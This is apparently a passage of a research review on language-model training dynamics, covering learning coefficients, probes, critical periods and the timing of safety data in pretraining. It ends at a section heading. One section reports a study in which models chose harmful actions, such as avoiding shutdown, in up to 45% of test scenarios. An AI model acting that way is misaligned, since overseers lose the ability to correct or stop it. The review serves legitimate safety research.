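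A narrower version of the local learning coefficient (LLC) measures one attention head at a time. In *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2024) used it to follow the heads of a two-layer model as their roles diverged. Heads with similar roles had similar LLC curves. Heads with a high LLC tended to memorise common word combinations, while those with a low LLC tended to follow simple rules such as induction.

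Researchers have since estimated the LLC in much larger models, using Pythia checkpoints with up to 6.9 billion parameters (Urdshals, Lau and colleagues, *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, 2025). Nobody knows the true LLC of such a model, so they compared their estimates with how coarsely they could round off the weights before the loss rose by a set amount. Models with higher LLCs were generally harder to compress, and the relationship was close to linear for much of training. This supports the LLC as a measure of overall complexity, but it doesn't show that changes in the LLC mark the formation of particular mechanisms.

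In *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (November 2026), Ji, Wang and Sun tested that connection on all 154 checkpoints of the 1-billion-parameter Pythia model. They removed or changed parts of the model's computation to identify 26 attention heads and feed-forward layers that help it close nested brackets correctly. Then, for each of the model's 144 components, they measured how steeply the loss rises when that component's weights change, which is a large part of what the LLC estimate captures.

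From one checkpoint to the next, changes in steepness correlated at 0.51 with changes in how much removing the component altered the model's predictions. Most of this correlation came from a trend shared by the whole model, because replacing each component's own effect with the median effect of all components gave almost the same result, 0.50. Another measure, closer to a count of the constrained directions, was more specific to individual components, but it correlated at only 0.09 with changes in the components that handle brackets.

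The same experiments exposed a problem with the usual sampling method. Under standard settings, sampling moved each weight by several times its typical size and changed the model's predictions, so the samples no longer described the region immediately around the model. Pulling the weights back hard enough to prevent this made the estimates depend mostly on the pull and hardly on the loss. At the final checkpoint, a more careful LLC estimate ranked the components in roughly the same order as the effect of removing them, with a correlation of 0.64, but the correlation fell to 0.16 for brackets in natural text.

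The computing power required is another obstacle. For a related method that also samples nearby weights, *Towards Spectroscopy* (2026) used 16 to 40 high-end processors at once on Pythia models with 14 million to 1.4 billion parameters. As of late 2026, the LLC can detect large changes in small transformers, but nobody has shown that it can identify a new mechanism in a model with billions of parameters.

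### Repeat runs and hidden transitions

A stage that appears in one run might be due to chance. *PolyPythias* (2025) added 45 runs to the Pythia family, giving ten seeds at each of five model sizes. It found that performance and internal representations developed similarly in most runs, with some exceptions. Barez and colleagues report that a few runs differed substantially from the rest, so a forecast based on one run can fail even if it would be correct for most runs.

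Although a model's general development is stable, some of its abilities may not be. Relation-level generalisation seems less reliable, at least in the small models trained on invented families and matching sets of entities, where it appeared in some runs but not others.

A smooth loss curve doesn't rule out stages either. Suppose a model learns 1,000 equally important skills, each in a single jump, and the jumps are evenly spread over 100,000 steps. The average loss then drops slightly every 100 steps, which looks like a straight line on a graph of the whole run. The quantisation model, a theory of how performance grows with scale, explains smooth loss curves in this way. It assumes that models learn separate units of ability at different times, because the data require some more often than others.

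The POLCA method looks for such hidden jumps by grouping training examples whose losses change in similar ways. It has found concepts that models learned abruptly while the overall loss showed nothing unusual. Another study, which followed a million tokens of text through five runs, found that the loss on individual tokens changed suddenly, and at consistent points in training across runs. These results make abrupt learning more plausible, but they are evidence against broad stages. If each concept has its own transition, a developer needs to know which concept to track and can predict little about one transition from the timing of another.

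### Whether facts and relations have stages of their own

Induction heads come closest to defining a stage for the whole model, but they form too early to show when a model learns most facts. They appear by about 5 billion tokens in the models that Olsson and colleagues studied. In OLMo, recall of individual facts was still only weakly related to their frequency after 41 billion tokens. Induction heads also copy from the current text, while recalling a country's capital requires information stored in the weights. If a quiz prompt includes several solved examples, though, a checkpoint with induction heads may do better because it can follow the pattern, even if it has learned no new facts.

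The phases in word prediction are closer to factual recall, because some facts are also common word sequences. "Capital of France is Paris" is a 5-gram, so a model can complete it by matching the previous four words. It could learn to do this in the second phase and still fail when a question uses different wording. But the test sentences in that study had no capitalised words except the first, which excludes almost all names of people and places, so the study can't show when models learn facts about them.

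The sudden rise on TriviaQA is the best evidence so far of a factual stage in models trained on ordinary text. It appeared in several sizes of Pythia, together with a change in internal geometry. But the rise may depend on how answers are scored, and nobody has shown that the change in geometry causes the improvement. The score also combines many facts, which models tend to learn at different times.

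The plateau in the biography experiments is a stronger candidate for a distinct stage, because changing the model's attention patterns changed how long the plateau lasted, but that evidence comes from artificial data. For relation-level generalisation, the clearest transition is the jump in accuracy on new people in the knowledge-graph experiments, but the model may only be copying a name.

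## What can be detected at a checkpoint, and how early

Developers can use a stage of training only if they recognise it during the run. The third premise of the argument for developmental windows is that they can recognise it before the model acts on what it has learned. A warning could come from the model's answers, from probes on its activations, or from measures of what the training loss is currently changing. Developers must be able to interpret the warning without knowing how the run ends, which rules out some methods researchers use on old checkpoints.

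### Why answers can lag behind learning

A language model scores each possible next token $v$ by multiplying its final activation $h$ by a list of numbers $w_v$, which the output matrix holds for that token:

$$\ell_v = h\cdot w_v .$$

Training changes both the activation and the output matrix, so a wrong answer can mean that the activation lacks the necessary information or that the output matrix doesn't yet use it. He and colleagues separated these two explanations in Pythia. After 1,000 training steps, the 1-billion-parameter model scored "is" above "are" as the next word after "The keys to the cabinet". When they combined the same activation with the output matrix from the end of training, "are" scored higher.

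A developer can't repeat this test during a run, because the final output matrix doesn't exist yet, but they can use a probe. In Pythia models with 1 billion and 6.9 billion parameters, probes could detect whether the subject was singular or plural before the model's own output matrix favoured the right verb. Output matrices from other intermediate checkpoints didn't favour the right verb that early either.

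The delay between when probes can detect a distinction and when a model's answers reflect it depends partly on how developers configure training. He et al. trained 31-million-parameter models on the first 10 billion tokens of Pythia's data and varied only the learning rate of the output matrix. A higher rate shortened the delay and hardly changed the final loss. They trained each model only once, but the result suggests that two models could learn a distinction at the same point in training and show it in their answers at different points.

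The wording of a request can also hide an ability. In *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities*, Park, Okawa and colleagues (2024) trained small image generators on large red circles, large blue circles and small red circles, then asked for small blue ones, which the models had never seen. With ordinary requests, some of the five runs succeeded after about 8,000 steps and others never did. When the researchers strengthened the model's internal signal for "blue", all five succeeded from about 6,000 steps. Exaggerating the colour in the request worked just as early and needs no access to the model's internals.

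In a harder test with photographs of faces, a model never produced women with hats on request within 2 million steps, although internal edits could make it do so from about 500,000. These image models were combining simple attributes, so the delays don't carry over to facts in language models. But Jang and colleagues found a similar obstacle with a model that knew fictional capitals but couldn't supply them in a list. When they replaced its activation at the answer position with one from a full sentence about a different country, accuracy rose from zero to about 95%. Because the new activation came from a sentence about another country, it can't have supplied the capital itself, only a cue for retrieving it.

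### Measuring hidden knowledge

*Inside-Out* gives a way to measure how much a model knows beyond what its answers reveal. For each question, the researchers collected correct and incorrect answers and scored them all. The model's knowledge under a given scoring method is

$$K=\frac{\text{pairs in which the correct answer scores higher}}{\text{all pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer}} .$$

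$K$ was calculated first with scores based on the model's output probabilities, then with scores from a probe trained to recognise correct answers from the model's activations. Hidden knowledge is the amount by which the probe's $K$ exceeds the highest $K$ from the output-based scores.

One question asked which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus whose name resembles that of a BMW engine. It had two correct answers ("Volvo" and "Volvo Buses") and four incorrect ones, giving eight pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer. The correct answer scored higher in three pairs when answers were scored by the model's probability of generating them, in five when the model was asked whether each answer was true, and in all eight with the probe.

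Across about 1,700 questions and three models, the probe's $K$ was on average 40% higher than the best score from the outputs. The gap was 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama, so no single correction would work for every model's quiz results. For about 9% of questions, the probe ranked the correct answer first even though the model never generated it in 1,000 attempts.

The three models had finished training and learned to follow instructions, so the experiment doesn't show how large the gap is at a pretraining checkpoint. The researchers also had to give the probe the correct answer to score. A developer worried about a particular dangerous fact could do the same, but this method can't find facts a model has learned that nobody thought to check.

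### What a successful probe shows

A probe is itself trained, so it may learn the task instead of reading the answer from the model. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a check. In one experiment, they trained probes to identify parts of speech from the activations of ELMo, an older language model. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag, which it kept wherever it appeared. A probe can get these tags right only by memorising which word has which tag. Selectivity is the difference between its accuracy on the real task and on the control:

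| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 points |
| Small network with one hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 points |

Both probes score highly on the real task, but the second could have got most of its score by memorising words. Ranking layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also reverse their order. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but they were more selective on the second (31.4 points against 26.0). Accuracy can also mislead when comparing checkpoints, because if training makes individual words easier to identify from the activations, a probe's accuracy may rise without the model learning anything new about parts of speech.

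Researchers can build such controls for relations too. *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (2021) tested whether probes could tell which countries share a border, and repeated the training ten times with shuffled labels. But success on random labels doesn't always come from the probe itself. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a probe that worked through prompts scored 74% on random part-of-speech tags, which made it look unselective, although another test in the same paper indicated the opposite. Activations that clearly identify each word may make random tags easier to learn. As Barez and colleagues put it, low selectivity leaves open what the probe is using, so it doesn't prove that the information is missing.

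For facts, a control task solves only part of the problem. A probe trained on the continents of some countries and tested on others can't have memorised random labels for the new ones, so its control accuracy will be at chance. But it could still use clues in the names, such as the ending "-stan", which usually means Asia. He et al. also probed the untrained model and the words of the prompt alone. If either probe does nearly as well as one on the trained checkpoint, the latter's success is weak evidence of what the model has learned.

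### Early probes, late answers and edits without effect

*Lagged Coupling* (Xun, 2026) has the largest reported gap between probes and answers. It covers six Pythia models, with 160 million to 12 billion parameters, at eight checkpoints each. The tasks had a designated answer token, and some prompts contained distracting words or a tempting wrong answer. Xun scored probes and answers by the chance that a randomly chosen positive case ranks above a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

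The probes scored at least 0.99 in every model from the first checkpoint tested, at step 1,000. The models' answers began near chance and improved much later:

| Training step | 1 billion | 2.8 billion | 6.9 billion | 12 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.65 | 0.53 | 0.57 | 0.52 |
| 8,000 | 0.53 | 0.62 | 0.57 | 0.56 |
| 32,000 | 0.61 | 0.79 | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| 143,000 | 0.71 | 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.91 |

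Xun also tested whether the readable information was causal. If $\hat w$ is the direction the probe uses, the edit changes an activation $a$ to

$$a+\lambda\hat w ,$$

where $\lambda$ sets the strength. The test then measures how much the right answer gains on its strongest competitor, compared with edits of the same size in random directions. In 43 of the 48 combinations of model and checkpoint, the effect could not be distinguished from that of a random edit. Four of the other five edits made the answers worse, all within the first 2,000 steps. The only helpful one, in the 12-billion-parameter model at step 8,000, had no such effect at step 16,000. About two of 48 comparisons would cross the threshold by chance, so this single success is weak evidence of a moment when the model was easier to steer.

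Xun concludes that probes can read information from a model long before anyone can use that information to control it, which would make probes good for monitoring but poor for control. The evidence for early readability is incomplete because the paper reports neither a control task nor a probe of the untrained models. A nearly perfect probe score at step 1,000, when the models' answers were close to guesswork, might come from clues in the wording of these narrow tasks.

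The evidence for the second half comes from one weak kind of edit. The direction that best separates two groups of activations may not be one that later layers use. Other edits work much better. Jang and colleagues, for example, restored most of the missing list answers with a single direction. In OLMo, Merullo and colleagues could redirect answers about some frequent relations at the earliest checkpoint they studied, after 41 billion tokens. Xun's measurements were also coarse for the largest models, those with 6.9 and 12 billion parameters. The smallest effect the method could detect in them was larger than any effect it found in any model.

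Xun fixed the hypotheses and decision rules in advance. The two main tests, of whether the onset of control shifts with model size and whether control develops steadily over training, were both inconclusive. About a third of the cases moved backwards on the chosen measure. A repeat on two sizes of OLMo 2 gave results in the same direction, but under the rules it could count only as a weak replication. Xun also reports that reading came before control in 11 out of 11 cases, but these were selected because their milestones followed a set order. Comparisons by size are also uncertain because the two largest models in Biderman and colleagues' suite started from differently initialised weights.

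This single-author work covers tasks about answer format and doesn't test factual recall. It supports caution about using a probe's direction to change a model, but it doesn't establish that relational knowledge is readable after 1,000 steps.

### What the loss is sensitive to

Probes show what is in the activations, but not whether training is still working on it. Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026), in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, proposed a measure called Concept Energy to find out. Like the local learning coefficient, it examines the loss around a checkpoint, but it does so for a concept that the researchers choose in advance. They calculate it as follows:

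1. They train a linear probe for the concept, for example part of speech. The probe's weights pick out $k$ directions among the $d$ dimensions of the activations.
2. They run ordinary text through the model and calculate the gradient of the loss with respect to the activations. This gives the directions in which a small change would affect the next-token loss most.
3. They find the share $\pi$ of the squared gradient that lies along the concept's directions. Random directions would capture a share of $k/d$ on average.
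4. They repeat the calculation with a probe trained on random labels, and subtract the result.

In symbols,

$$\text{Concept Energy}=\log_2\frac{\pi_{\text{real}}}{k/d}-\log_2\frac{\pi_{\text{control}}}{k/d}.$$

Suppose the activations have 1,000 dimensions and the concept takes up ten, so random directions would capture 1% of the squared gradient. If the concept's directions capture 8% and the control's capture 2%, Concept Energy is $3-1=2$. The loss is then four times as sensitive to the concept's directions as to the control's.

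Wang and colleagues measured 12 concepts at 19 checkpoints of the Pythia models with 410 million and 1 billion parameters. Five of the concepts were statistics of word sequences, such as how common a token is. Four concerned grammar, and three concerned meaning (types of named entity, and broad categories of nouns and verbs). For the grammar and meaning concepts, Concept Energy mostly peaked between steps 64 and 1,000.

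They compared the first clear peak with the steepest rise in the probe's selectivity, and treated the two as simultaneous if they were less than half a checkpoint interval apart. The peak came at or before the rise for all 12 concepts in the smaller model and for 11 in the larger one. The exception was part of speech, for which it came slightly later. The result depends heavily on which point of the energy curve counts:

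| Point on the energy curve | 410 million: before / same / after | 1 billion: before / same / after |
|---|---|---|
| First clear peak | 11 / 1 / 0 | 9 / 2 / 1 |
| Highest peak | 8 / 2 / 2 | 7 / 3 / 2 |
| Half of the total energy reached | 4 / 5 / 3 | 4 / 5 / 3 |

Using the first peak suits the question of when the loss first becomes sensitive to a concept, but it also tends to give an early date. About 45% of the curves for individual layers had more than one peak, and some rose again after the probe had stopped improving. Those later rises are the more distinctive finding, because the probe's flat accuracy curve doesn't show them. They suggest that the loss can remain sensitive to a concept, or become sensitive to it again, long after a probe can read it.

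As a live warning, the method is late, because a peak is recognisable only after the curve has started to fall. The checkpoints in this study were spaced at roughly doubling intervals, so a peak at step 256 would not have been visible until about step 512. The method also needs a probe and labelled examples at every checkpoint, so it can't discover a concept that nobody thought to look for. It measures how sensitive the loss is to activations, and Wang and colleagues point out that this doesn't show that the model relies on the concept.

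### How much warning developers would get

Wang and colleagues compared all three signals for subject-verb agreement in the smaller model. The probe improved fastest around step 297, Concept Energy first peaked around step 357, and the model's choices between grammatical and ungrammatical sentences improved fastest around step 1,414. The first two points are too close together to distinguish, so Concept Energy gave no earlier warning here than an ordinary probe. Both came roughly 1,100 steps (about 2.3 billion tokens, or less than 1% of the run) before the change in behaviour.

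This probe's eventual accuracy of about 93% is much less impressive than it looks, because a classifier that saw only the last token before the verb was right 85% of the time. Always choosing the more common answer gave 67%. The classifier probably did so well because the test sentences put nouns of the opposite number between the subject and the verb, which gives the answer away.

None of the 12 concepts is a fact or a relation, so the closest comparison for relational knowledge is Merullo and colleagues' study of OLMo. For some relations, accuracy rose before the linear map improved, and for others it rose afterwards. A developer who waited for the map to improve would therefore have been warned in time about only some relations.

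A probe can give a short warning early in training for grammar. The third premise remains unproven for relational knowledge, because nobody has followed the same facts through pretraining with well-controlled probes, varied questions and a measure of the loss.

### When a mechanism reverses its role

An early signal is useful for forecasting only if what it detects keeps the same role later in training. Dahiya and Blondin (2026), in *Copying Before Suppression*, found a case in which it doesn't. The test sentence is "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right next word is "Mary", because John is the one giving the drink. For a period early in training, Pythia models give "John" the higher probability. In the 160-million-parameter model, accuracy in choosing between the two names fell to 32% at step 2,000 before recovering almost completely. The loss on ordinary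 text kept falling throughout. All nine repeat runs had the same dip, with an average low of 28%.

The cause was an imbalance between two mechanisms. Some attention heads copied the repeated name to the output. Dahiya and Blondin confirmed this by changing the name that these heads received from its first mention, which made the heads promote the new name. When they replaced the heads' output with an average from other prompts, the model's preference moved towards the right answer.

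The second mechanism appeared later. In the finished model, a head that lowers the score of the repeated name directs 93% of its attention from the end of the sentence to that name's second mention. That share was less than 1% at the low point and reached 85% within another 1,000 steps. To test whether this head mattered, the researchers copied only its final weights into the early model. Accuracy rose to 69%. The same change raised accuracy to 89% in the model with 410 million parameters and to 81% in the model with 1 billion.

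The activation at the second "John" also switched from harmful to helpful. Replacing it with random numbers raised the early model's preference for the right name by 0.92 in token score, enough to make that name the favourite on average. In the finished model, the same replacement lowered the preference by 4.13 and made the wrong name the favourite. The activation at this position reversed similarly in OLMo, and two GPT-2 models developed the mechanisms in the same order. Dahiya and Blondin don't claim that all these models use the same heads.

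Someone who inspected the model at step 2,000 could have correctly identified a mechanism that was causing errors and still drawn the wrong conclusion about whether to remove it, because later training made information from the repeated name useful. The experiment does not show what would have happened if a developer had blocked copying then, because the researchers edited saved checkpoints and didn't continue training from them. Suppression may also develop only once there is copying to suppress.

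The dip is also easy to misdate because Pythia's regular checkpoints are too widely spaced. Dahiya and Blondin therefore used a separately trained model saved every 50 steps around the dip. In that model, the dip reached its lowest point at step 2,850.

This task concerns names in the prompt, but the components that recall stored facts are no more stable. In OLMo, an attention head that contributed only to particular facts kept that role from one checkpoint to the next about half the time. A monitor that tracks one such head could therefore be watching a head that no longer contributes to a fact, even though the model can still recall it.

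### Checkpoints that were copies

All of this assumes that a checkpoint contains the weights its label promises. In 2026, researchers found that some public files for the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model did not. Pythia comes in a standard version and a version trained on data with duplicate documents removed. William Li (2026), in *Learning (to reproduce Pythia 2.8b) pretraining*, compared five generations of the 2.8-billion-parameter files and found that the current standard version had two different faults, depending on the file format:

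- In the single-file formats, every checkpoint held the same weights, which were almost identical to those of the finished deduplicated model.
- In the format split across several files, each checkpoint was a copy of the deduplicated model at the same step.

The first fault would make it look as if nothing changed during training, or as if the model had all its knowledge from the start. The second is harder to notice because the files come from a real training run, but not the one named on the label. The two oldest generations had no noticeable problems, and neither did the current deduplicated files. Li reported that EleutherAI was correcting the others.

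Xun's study detected the problem with a content hash, a short fingerprint computed from the weights in a file. Identical weights give identical fingerprints, so the study required every checkpoint in a run to have a different one. Checking file sizes or whether the files loaded would not have revealed the problem. Comparing fingerprints within one run exposes the first fault but not the second, because the copied checkpoints differ from one another. To detect the second, researchers also have to compare fingerprints between the two versions of the model.

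A hash can't show which data a model was trained on. Li partly retrained the deduplicated 2.8-billion-parameter model on the standard and deduplicated data sets, and the standard data consistently gave weights slightly closer to the published ones. For a 70-million-parameter control model, the deduplicated data gave the closer match, as expected. Li calls the evidence convincing but not conclusive. If the larger model was in fact trained on the standard data, anyone who counted facts in the deduplicated text to explain what it learned used the wrong data set.

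## When a change to training has the most effect

The fourth premise of the argument for developmental windows is that a change to training works better during one stage than before or after it. A fair test requires making the same change at several points and holding everything else constant, including how much new data the model trains on. This is difficult because data that developers introduce early usually stays in the mix longer.

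### Critical periods

A critical period is a stretch of early learning in which a temporary fault in the input causes lasting damage. For example, if surgeons remove a child's cataract too late, the eye may never see normally. Biologists usually explain critical periods by chemical changes that make the brain less adaptable with age. *Critical Learning Periods in Deep Networks* (Achille, Rovere and Soatto, 2017) found critical periods in artificial networks, which have no such chemistry.

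One study trained a network to classify small photographs, which were blurred for the first part of training by shrinking them from 32 pixels square to 8 and enlarging them again. Every run then continued for 160 more passes through the sharp images. If the blur lasted beyond the first 40 to 60 passes, the network never caught up with one trained only on sharp images, and its error rate was up to three times as high.

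A longer blur might do more harm because it is longer, so the researchers also fixed the blur at 40 passes and varied when it began. It did the most harm when it began around pass 30, while accuracy was still climbing quickly, and little or no harm when it began after accuracy had levelled off.

The kind of fault mattered too. Networks soon recovered from a period of training on upside-down images or shuffled labels. Pure noise did less damage than blur, probably because the network learned nothing about photographs from noise but learned from blurred images that photographs have no fine detail. The damage was greater in deeper networks. The effect also appeared with the Adam optimiser and with a constant learning rate, so a falling learning rate can't be the whole explanation.

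Achille and colleagues also found a sign of the critical period inside the network. The Fisher information measures how strongly a network's predictions depend on its weights, and they tracked its total over all the weights:

$$\mathrm{tr}(F)=\mathbb{E}_{x,y}\big[\,\lVert\nabla_w \log p_w(y\mid x)\rVert^2\,\big].$$

Here $x$ is an image, $w$ is the network's weights, and $y$ is a label sampled from the network's own predictions. The total rose steeply early in training and fell once accuracy levelled off, and the network's sensitivity to blur followed a similar curve. As with Concept Energy, developers would recognise the peak only after it had passed.

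Kleinman, Achille and Soatto (2023), in *Critical Learning Periods Emerge Even in Deep Linear Networks*, reproduced the effect in deep linear networks, the kind whose learning equations Saxe and colleagues had solved. Their network had two parallel pathways, like two eyes, whose outputs were added together. When they blocked learning in one pathway early in training, the other learned all the modes and kept them. A block in the middle of training affected only the modes the network had not yet learned, and a late block had almost no effect.

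Suppose the network in the canary example had two equal pathways with a combined starting strength of 0.01, and one of them stopped learning at $2\tau$ and resumed only after the other had finished. The growth curves imply that the pathways would share the general mode equally, but the working pathway would hold 57% of the animal–plant mode and 82% of the canary–salmon mode. Each mode therefore has its own critical period, which ends as the network learns it.

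In that experiment, the network as a whole still gave the right answers, and the block only changed which pathway produced them. *Plastic Learning with Deep Fourier Features* (2024) therefore distinguishes this effect from a network losing its ability to learn.

Kleinman and colleagues did find lasting harm to generalisation in a second experiment. They trained linear networks on one table, then on filling the gaps in a different 100-by-100 table with 2,000 known entries. Early training on a table with ten modes made deep networks worse at completing one with five, and longer early training did more harm. With 3,000 or more known entries, the harm disappeared. If language models behave similarly, early training should have the most lasting effects where later data are scarce, as they are for rare facts.

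Evidence from language learning is mixed. People find a second language harder to learn after early childhood, and adults who stop using their first language usually keep it. Constantinescu, Pimentel and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating Critical Period Effects in Language Acquisition through Neural Language Models*, found that language models don't show these effects by default. The researchers could produce the effects by adding a penalty partway through training that made the models less adaptable. *Lost but not erased* (2026) reports that speech networks keep traces of an early language after an abrupt and complete switch to another, with no change in how adaptable the networks are. The two results are compatible, because a model can stop performing well in a language and still retain something of it.

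### Safety data after 0%, 20% or 60% of training

In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues varied timing in models with 1.7 billion parameters, each trained on 600 billion tokens. They made safety data from harmful web pages in several ways:

- Another language model rewrote pages to keep useful information and explain the danger.
- The most harmful pages became conversations in which an assistant refuses a request.
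- In one version of the experiment, harmful text also contained a special tag, inserted at random at about 5% of token positions, so that the model learned to associate the tag with harm.

The models began receiving this data after 0%, 20% or 60% of training, or never. Until then they saw only text rated as safe.

The researchers then measured how often the models complied with harmful requests under two kinds of decoding, which is the procedure for turning a model's probabilities into text. In ordinary decoding, the model drew each token at random from its ten most probable options. In guided decoding, it worked on ten drafts at once and dropped those most likely to continue with the harm tag. These starting points gave the safest models:

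| Test | Ordinary decoding | Decoding guided by harm tags |
|---|---|---|
| After pretraining | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| After training to follow instructions | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| After further training on school mathematics | About 20% | 0% |
| Under attack with optimised nonsense text | Little difference | 20% or 60% |

The mathematics test matters because even harmless fine-tuning can weaken the effects of safety training. The paper is inconsistent about the best starting point on this test with ordinary decoding. The main text gives about 20%, the abstract 20–60%, and the caption to the results 0% or 20%, so a precise optimum would be hard to defend.

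Probes separated safe from harmful text most cleanly in models that had received safety data from the beginning, though the advantage was slight when the data had no tags. An early start also usually helped with guided decoding, as expected, because that method relies on the model's association between harm and the tag. Under ordinary decoding, however, the models in which probes separated the two kinds of text most cleanly were not the safest.

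Starting safety data earliest also went with better factual recall. Models answered 12.7% of TriviaQA questions correctly when the data started at 0%, 10.0% when it started at 20%, 5.8% when it started at 60%, and 6.0% without any safety data. The rewritten pages may have preserved facts that the safe text lacked. The improvement was not general, since average scores across all seven benchmarks differed by less than two percentage points.

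An earlier start also means more safety data. Models that started at 0% used the new mix for all 600 billion tokens, while those that started at 20% and 60% used it for 480 billion and 240 billion. Sam and colleagues acknowledge this but reply that more safety data did not consistently make models safer. That rules out more always being better, but there could still be a best amount of safety data rather than a best time to introduce it. Diluting the mix for models that started earlier, so that every model received the same total amount of safety data, would have separated the two explanations.

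The models trained on safe text until their safety data started, which also limits what developers can conclude. A model that started safety data at 20% of training was exposed to both harmful subjects and guidance about them later than a model that started at 0%. The experiment doesn't show what happens if developers train on ordinary web text first and add safety data afterwards. Every model received safety data until the end of training, so the results can't show that safety data stops working if it is added after a certain point.

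### Removing knowledge or shaping its use

The best timing may depend on whether developers want a model to lack some knowledge or to use it well. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) wanted their models to lack knowledge about biological hazards. Their strict filter removed any document with at least two terms from a list of 6,178. It cut about 8% of the documents from the 500-billion-token main phase of pretraining and 9% from a final phase of 50 billion tokens.

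When the models had to score each possible answer to a hazard question separately, filtering reduced accuracy from 36% to 24%, roughly the level of guessing. Average performance on four general benchmarks fell by only half a point. The filtered models also resisted 10,000 steps of further training on the kind of biology papers the filter was meant to remove. Methods that suppressed the knowledge after training failed much sooner. Filtering did not stop the models from using hazardous information in the prompt.

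O'Brien and colleagues also compared strict and lenient filters in the two phases. All four combinations gave average accuracies of 30–31% on the hazard questions, compared with 40% without filtering. Every filtered model had some filter in both phases, so these results don't show whether developers could wait until the final phase to start filtering.

Removing toxic text from the training data can make a model's toxicity harder to control later. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained models with 1 billion parameters on a fixed amount of clean text, plus posts from 4chan, an internet forum known for abusive language. The posts made up between 0% and 25% of the data. The model trained with 10% 4chan posts scored 49.5 for toxicity on a 100-point scale, compared with 41.4 for the model trained on clean text alone. After a weak edit to the models' activations,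 the first scored 16.3 and the clean model 36.3.

The benefit shrank when 4chan posts made up more than 10% of the data. It also depended on the treatment, since ordinary supervised fine-tuning brought the two models to nearly the same level, 37.6 and 39.3. Li and colleagues suggest that more examples help a model represent toxicity separately from other concepts, which makes it easier to suppress. They varied the amount of toxic text but not its timing, though their optimum at 10% makes it more plausible that the safety-data results are partly due to there being a best amount of safety data.

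O'Brien and colleagues offer a speculative explanation for the difference between hazardous facts and toxicity. Precise scientific knowledge comes from a small set of documents, so a model that isn't trained on them can't easily reconstruct it. Toxic behaviour needs little precise knowledge, and a model may have to recognise it to avoid it. If they are right, developers should filter some kinds of data and add explanations to others.

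In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether training on text about AI affects how a model behaves as an AI assistant. They gave 6.9-billion-parameter models thousands of scenarios, each with an acceptable action and a harmful one that would bring an advantage such as avoiding shutdown. A model trained on ordinary data chose the harmful action 45% of the time. Filtering out most discussion of AI reduced this to 31%. Adding artificial documents about well-behaved AI, which made up about 1% of the data, reduced it to 9%.

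The documents could have taught the model the answers to questions about the same scenarios, but the rate also fell from 40% to 6% on questions the researchers had written no documents about. Random choice would give 50%, so the ordinary model, at 40%, may have had little preference either way. The result is better evidence that the documents created a preference for good behaviour than that they corrected a strong preference for bad behaviour.

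Tice and colleagues added about 5.5 billion tokens of these documents throughout training, or 500 million tokens in only the last 9% or the final 1%. Before the models were trained to follow instructions, later additions had the larger effect. After that training, the model that had received the documents throughout chose harmful actions 13.2% of the time, compared with 15.2% for the model that had received them in the final 1%. Adding about a tenth as much data at the end therefore achieved nearly the same result.

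The late data were also far more concentrated, making up half of the tokens in that final 1%, and the researchers trained only one model per condition. A two-point difference is too small to establish which schedule is better. The comparison still weakens the case that developers must act during an early window, at least for this behaviour.

Spreading stories about badly behaved AI throughout pretraining at first made the model choose harmful actions more often. After instruction training, it chose them less often than the ordinary model did. When the stories appeared only late, some models remained worse. Early exposure may have made the bad behaviour easier for later training to correct, much as Li and colleagues found with toxicity, but this experiment doesn't establish the cause.

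### Acting early or late

The argument for acting early is that later learning builds on structure that is still forming. Early changes may also last longer. *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning* (2026) provides the best evidence for this, from an experiment in which models saw the same total amount of music data, split differently between pretraining and later training. Moving more of the data into pretraining made the models slightly worse on music immediately after the music training, but they retained more of what they had learned about music after further training on chemistry.

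Models may also become less able to learn new things as pretraining continues, which researchers call a loss of plasticity. In *Knowledge Entropy Decay during Language Model Pretraining Hinders New Knowledge Acquisition*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2024) measured knowledge entropy, which is high when a model draws on many sources of stored information and low when it relies on a few. Entropy fell throughout pretraining, and the models became worse at acquiring and keeping new knowledge. Making inactive sources more active improved both abilities, which suggests that the link is more than a coincidence.

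This doesn't establish how quickly the ability declines. Chang and colleagues added invented facts to OLMo's training data and found no period in which the model learned them especially readily. A gradual loss of plasticity would also be a reason to change training as early as possible, but there would be no distinct window for doing so.

Very long pretraining can make a model harder to train further. *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (2025) found this in models of several sizes and designs. Its theory predicts the most damage when the new task differs greatly from pretraining. Safety training could be such a task, so developers who leave all of it until the end may find it harder to change the model without harming its other abilities. But the finding is about fine-tuning in general, and safety training could be an exception.

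Changing training late also has advantages. The model has already learned the concepts that the new data refer to, and less training remains that could overwrite the change. Developers can also try several versions from the same checkpoint without repeating the whole run. *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* (2026) reports that, for some tasks, mixing old pretraining data into later training can make early exposure unnecessary, so some material may not need to appear in pretraining at all.

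The best time to introduce new data depends on how much of the mix it makes up. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) varied the start of a phase with extra computer code from 12 billion to 105 billion tokens into pretraining, and the share of specialised data from 10% to 80%. Starting early with a high share gave the largest gains on code, but when the phase started at 105 billion tokens, a share of 80% did much worse than 10%. Developers who compare early and late changes using only one mixture could therefore blame the timing for a poor result caused by the share they chose.

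The falling learning rate also complicates the comparison, because data added late change the weights less, but later training overwrites less of what the model learns from them. *Data Schedules and Learning Rate Schedules Should Be Designed Together* (2026) studies the two schedules jointly while holding the amount of specialised data fixed. A result such as "add the data after 60% of training" may hold only for the learning-rate schedule used in the experiment.

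### Changes timed to a measured transition
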